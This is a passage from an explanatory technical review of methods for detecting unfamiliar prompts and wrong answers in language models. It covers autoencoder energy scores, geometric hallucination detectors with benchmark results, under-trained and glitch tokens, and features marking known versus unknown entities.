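The energy score depends on the training data of both the language model and the autoencoder. The small model and its autoencoder were trained on the same 650 million tokens of children's stories, so the same inputs were unfamiliar to both.

The company Goodfire trained its autoencoder on the internal states Llama produced while processing LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. If s and the pᵢ come from that collection, as the formula specifies, the score measures how unusual a prompt is compared with chatbot conversations, rather than with Llama's pretraining data. A page of tax law might score highly because people rarely paste tax law into a chat, even if the pretraining data contained a lot of it.

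Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders for the small model from several random starting points, using the same training text each time, and got nearly identical results. To find out how much the boundary depends on that text, someone could train two autoencoders for the same language model, one on chats and one on web pages, and see whether they give high scores to the same prompts.

The researchers also tried to use the features to correct errors. In Spoken-SQuAD, a model answers questions about passages from error-filled speech-recognition transcripts. They fine-tuned Llama so that its features on these transcripts moved towards its average features on the clean originals. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on transcripts, nearly as high as the untuned model's 60.0% on clean text. But fine-tuning also raised the score on clean text to 67.9%,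 so the gap between clean and faulty text shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with transcription errors.

### Detectors borrowed from image classification

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs must label a zebra as one or the other. Out-of-distribution detectors for such classifiers look for signs that the network's output is uncertain. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of these detectors to find wrong answers from language models. It treats each choice of a next token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible class.

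In the last step before producing a token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each score is the dot product of the model's internal state z and that token's stored weight vector w, sometimes plus a constant b. The token with the highest score is the model's top choice.

The simpler detector, NCI, measures how closely z points in the direction of the top choice's weight vector, multiplied by the length of that vector. The other, fDBD, estimates how far z would have to move before a different token c became the top choice:

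distance = ((w_top − w_c) · z + b_top − b_c) / ‖w_top − w_c‖

If the top choice scores 6 points higher than an alternative and their weight vectors are 2 apart, the distance is 3. The detector divides this distance by z's distance from a central point and averages the result over the most likely alternatives. Both detectors then average their scores over the tokens in the answer. A low average suggests the answer is wrong.

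The original detectors used the average internal state over the training data as the central point. Nobody can calculate that for a language model with trillions of training tokens, so Liu, Pourreza and colleagues substituted the point where the scores of all tokens are as equal as possible. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has no constants b, that point is zero. On a common-sense test, NCI had an AUC of 66.1% with this substitute and 62.8% with the average internal state over the test's own training questions.

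They compared the detectors with ten others on common sense (CSQA), school maths (GSM8K) and algebra (AQuA). The table shows the AUC, as a percentage, for some of the methods. Semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between them, used three samples per question. The other methods needed only the answer itself.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
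|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.6 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 64.2 | 74.3 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
| NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| fDBD | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

The geometric detectors usually did best, and they added less than 1 millisecond to the 32 milliseconds the model took per token. Semantic entropy did worse, possibly because it compares repeated samples, which is hard when a problem has many valid solutions. The new detectors still make many mistakes. Given one wrong answer and one right one, fDBD rates the wrong one as less certain about 69% of the time. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues add that the geometric detectors' advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long.

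The paper presents hallucination detection as a form of OOD detection because both involve measuring uncertainty. This blurs the difference between a wrong answer and an unfamiliar prompt. The paper counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, including an arithmetic slip in an ordinary school problem. None of the tests used prompts chosen for being unfamiliar. Once the average over the training data drops out of the formula, no part of the score compares the prompt with that data.

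A model can be unsure about a familiar prompt, such as when it has to guess a birthday or a sentence could continue in several good ways. It may also be certain about an unfamiliar one. The small DataAlchemy models nearly always made the same wrong substitution on an unseen combination of operations, so their uncertainty may well have been low.

To check whether a signal detects unfamiliar prompts or only wrong answers, a tester could use a model whose training data is fully known and group its answers by whether the prompt was familiar and whether the answer was right. A signal that detects unfamiliarity should give different scores to familiar and unfamiliar prompts even when the model answers both correctly.

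### Tokens that barely appeared in training

Testers can sometimes pinpoint a gap in the training data if it concerns a single token. Developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model and often from different text, so some tokens in its vocabulary hardly ever occur in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024) call these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a notorious example that made models behave strangely.

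Common words can also produce such tokens. Most tokenizers start with small pieces of text and repeatedly merge pairs that often occur together, keeping the intermediate pieces in the vocabulary. The fragment "rastructure" is a step in building "Infrastructure", but it seldom appears by itself once the longer token exists.

How rarely a token occurs in training affects its embedding, the row of numbers the model stores for it. When a model keeps separate embeddings for input and output, training on a piece of text directly adjusts only the input rows of tokens that occur in it. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, so the input row of a token that never occurs shrinks towards zero. Anyone with the model's parameters can find such tokens by measuring the length of each input row.

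This doesn't work in models that use the same embedding rows for input and output. In these models, every training step makes the tokens that didn't come next slightly less probable, so the rows of tokens that never come next all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, then look for other rows that point the same way.

They then check the model's behaviour on the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using repetitive prompts that would lead a model to produce almost any normal token. If the model never gives a token a probability of at least 1%, they count that token as confirmed.

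OLMo 7B's training data is open, so this method can be compared with actual token counts. The measures tracked how often each token occurred, from almost never to most often. Running the behavioural check on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 of them, while checking only the most suspicious 2% confirmed 175.

Comparing two models with the same tokenizer supports the idea that missing data causes under-trained tokens. EleutherAI trained the tokenizer on the Pile. Pythia was trained on the Pile too, but OLMo was trained on different data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in Pythia 6.7B and 175 in OLMo 7B.

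Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained in the models they studied. They also tried some of these tokens on commercial models. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of them, and then couldn't distinguish the original text from their incorrect copy. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, collected 7,895 tokens from ten open and commercial models that cause strange behaviour.

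Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They tested every token in several open models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17.2% of tokens failed at least one task, and in Qwen3.8-27B, 11.9% did. Most of these tokens are probably not under-trained. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only about 0.4% of the vocabulary in Llama 3 8B as under-trained, and models often miscount the letters in common words too.

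Tang, Qi and colleagues then replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. When given "fortawesome", which refers to an icon library, one model described a game about building forts. After the replacement, it gave a relevant answer. Across ten models, this method repaired an average of 85% of the faulty tokens without changing the models. Because the text and the task stayed the same, neither missing knowledge nor task difficulty can fully explain the original failures.

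An under-trained token is an unusually clear case of out-of-distribution failure. The failure is repeatable and affects a definite set of prompts, and writing the same text with other tokens gives a closely matched comparison. If the model's training data is open, researchers can also count how often the token occurred in it. But searching for under-trained tokens can't find a missing topic or skill. Base-9 arithmetic, for example, has no embedding row of its own, and the tokens in a question about it are all common.

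Even for tokens, the length of a row can be misleading. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the parameters of OpenAI's open-weight model to infer things about the company's secret data. A reader objected that many factors affect the length of a row, and that the argument assumes a particular use of weight decay. Land and Bartolo's results support the objection. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so they couldn't use the length of its input rows and had to rely on the output side.

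### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how Google's Gemma 2 models process the names of people and other entities. At the last token of a name, some features were active almost exclusively for entities familiar to the model, and others almost exclusively for unfamiliar ones.

When the researchers artificially strengthened a known-entity feature during a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent facts. The feature seems to make the model more likely to answer, whether or not it has relevant facts to recall.

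A similar mistake could happen without interference. Suppose a scientist's name appears on hundreds of papers in the training data, but their birthday appears nowhere. The name could activate the known-entity feature, and the model would give a date instead of abstaining. This might be why DeepSeek-V3 produced three false birthdays for Adam Kalai, though nobody has looked at its features for that question. If so, the feature would correctly mark his name as familiar but wouldn't indicate whether the model had learned his birthday.

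A model's internal states may also reflect uncertainty that its output doesn't show. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, compared the internal states of several open models on 500 factual questions and 2,000 impossible ones, such as questions with false premises. The two kinds of question produced clearly different states, but the states differed mostly along directions that have little effect on which token the model outputs.

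The models' confidence in their output varied less consistently. In Qwen3 32B, it averaged 0.269 on the factual questions, 0.270 on the impossible ones and 0.266 on a set of harder questions that models often get wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about half as high on the impossible and harder questions as on the factual ones, so that model's output reflected some of the uncertainty.

Ruscio and Thompson then trained a simple classifier to recognise uncertain questions from the internal states of two smaller models. When it detected one, they raised the score of a token such as "unsure", and the models began declining to answer again. This shows that the internal states contained information about uncertainty, but the result is otherwise unsurprising, since raising a token's score makes the model more likely to produce it.

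The classifier could also have learned to detect wording, because impossible questions tend to be phrased unusually. And an impossible question need not be unfamiliar. "Who was the king of France in 1950?" uses common words and a very common type of question, but France had no king in 1950.
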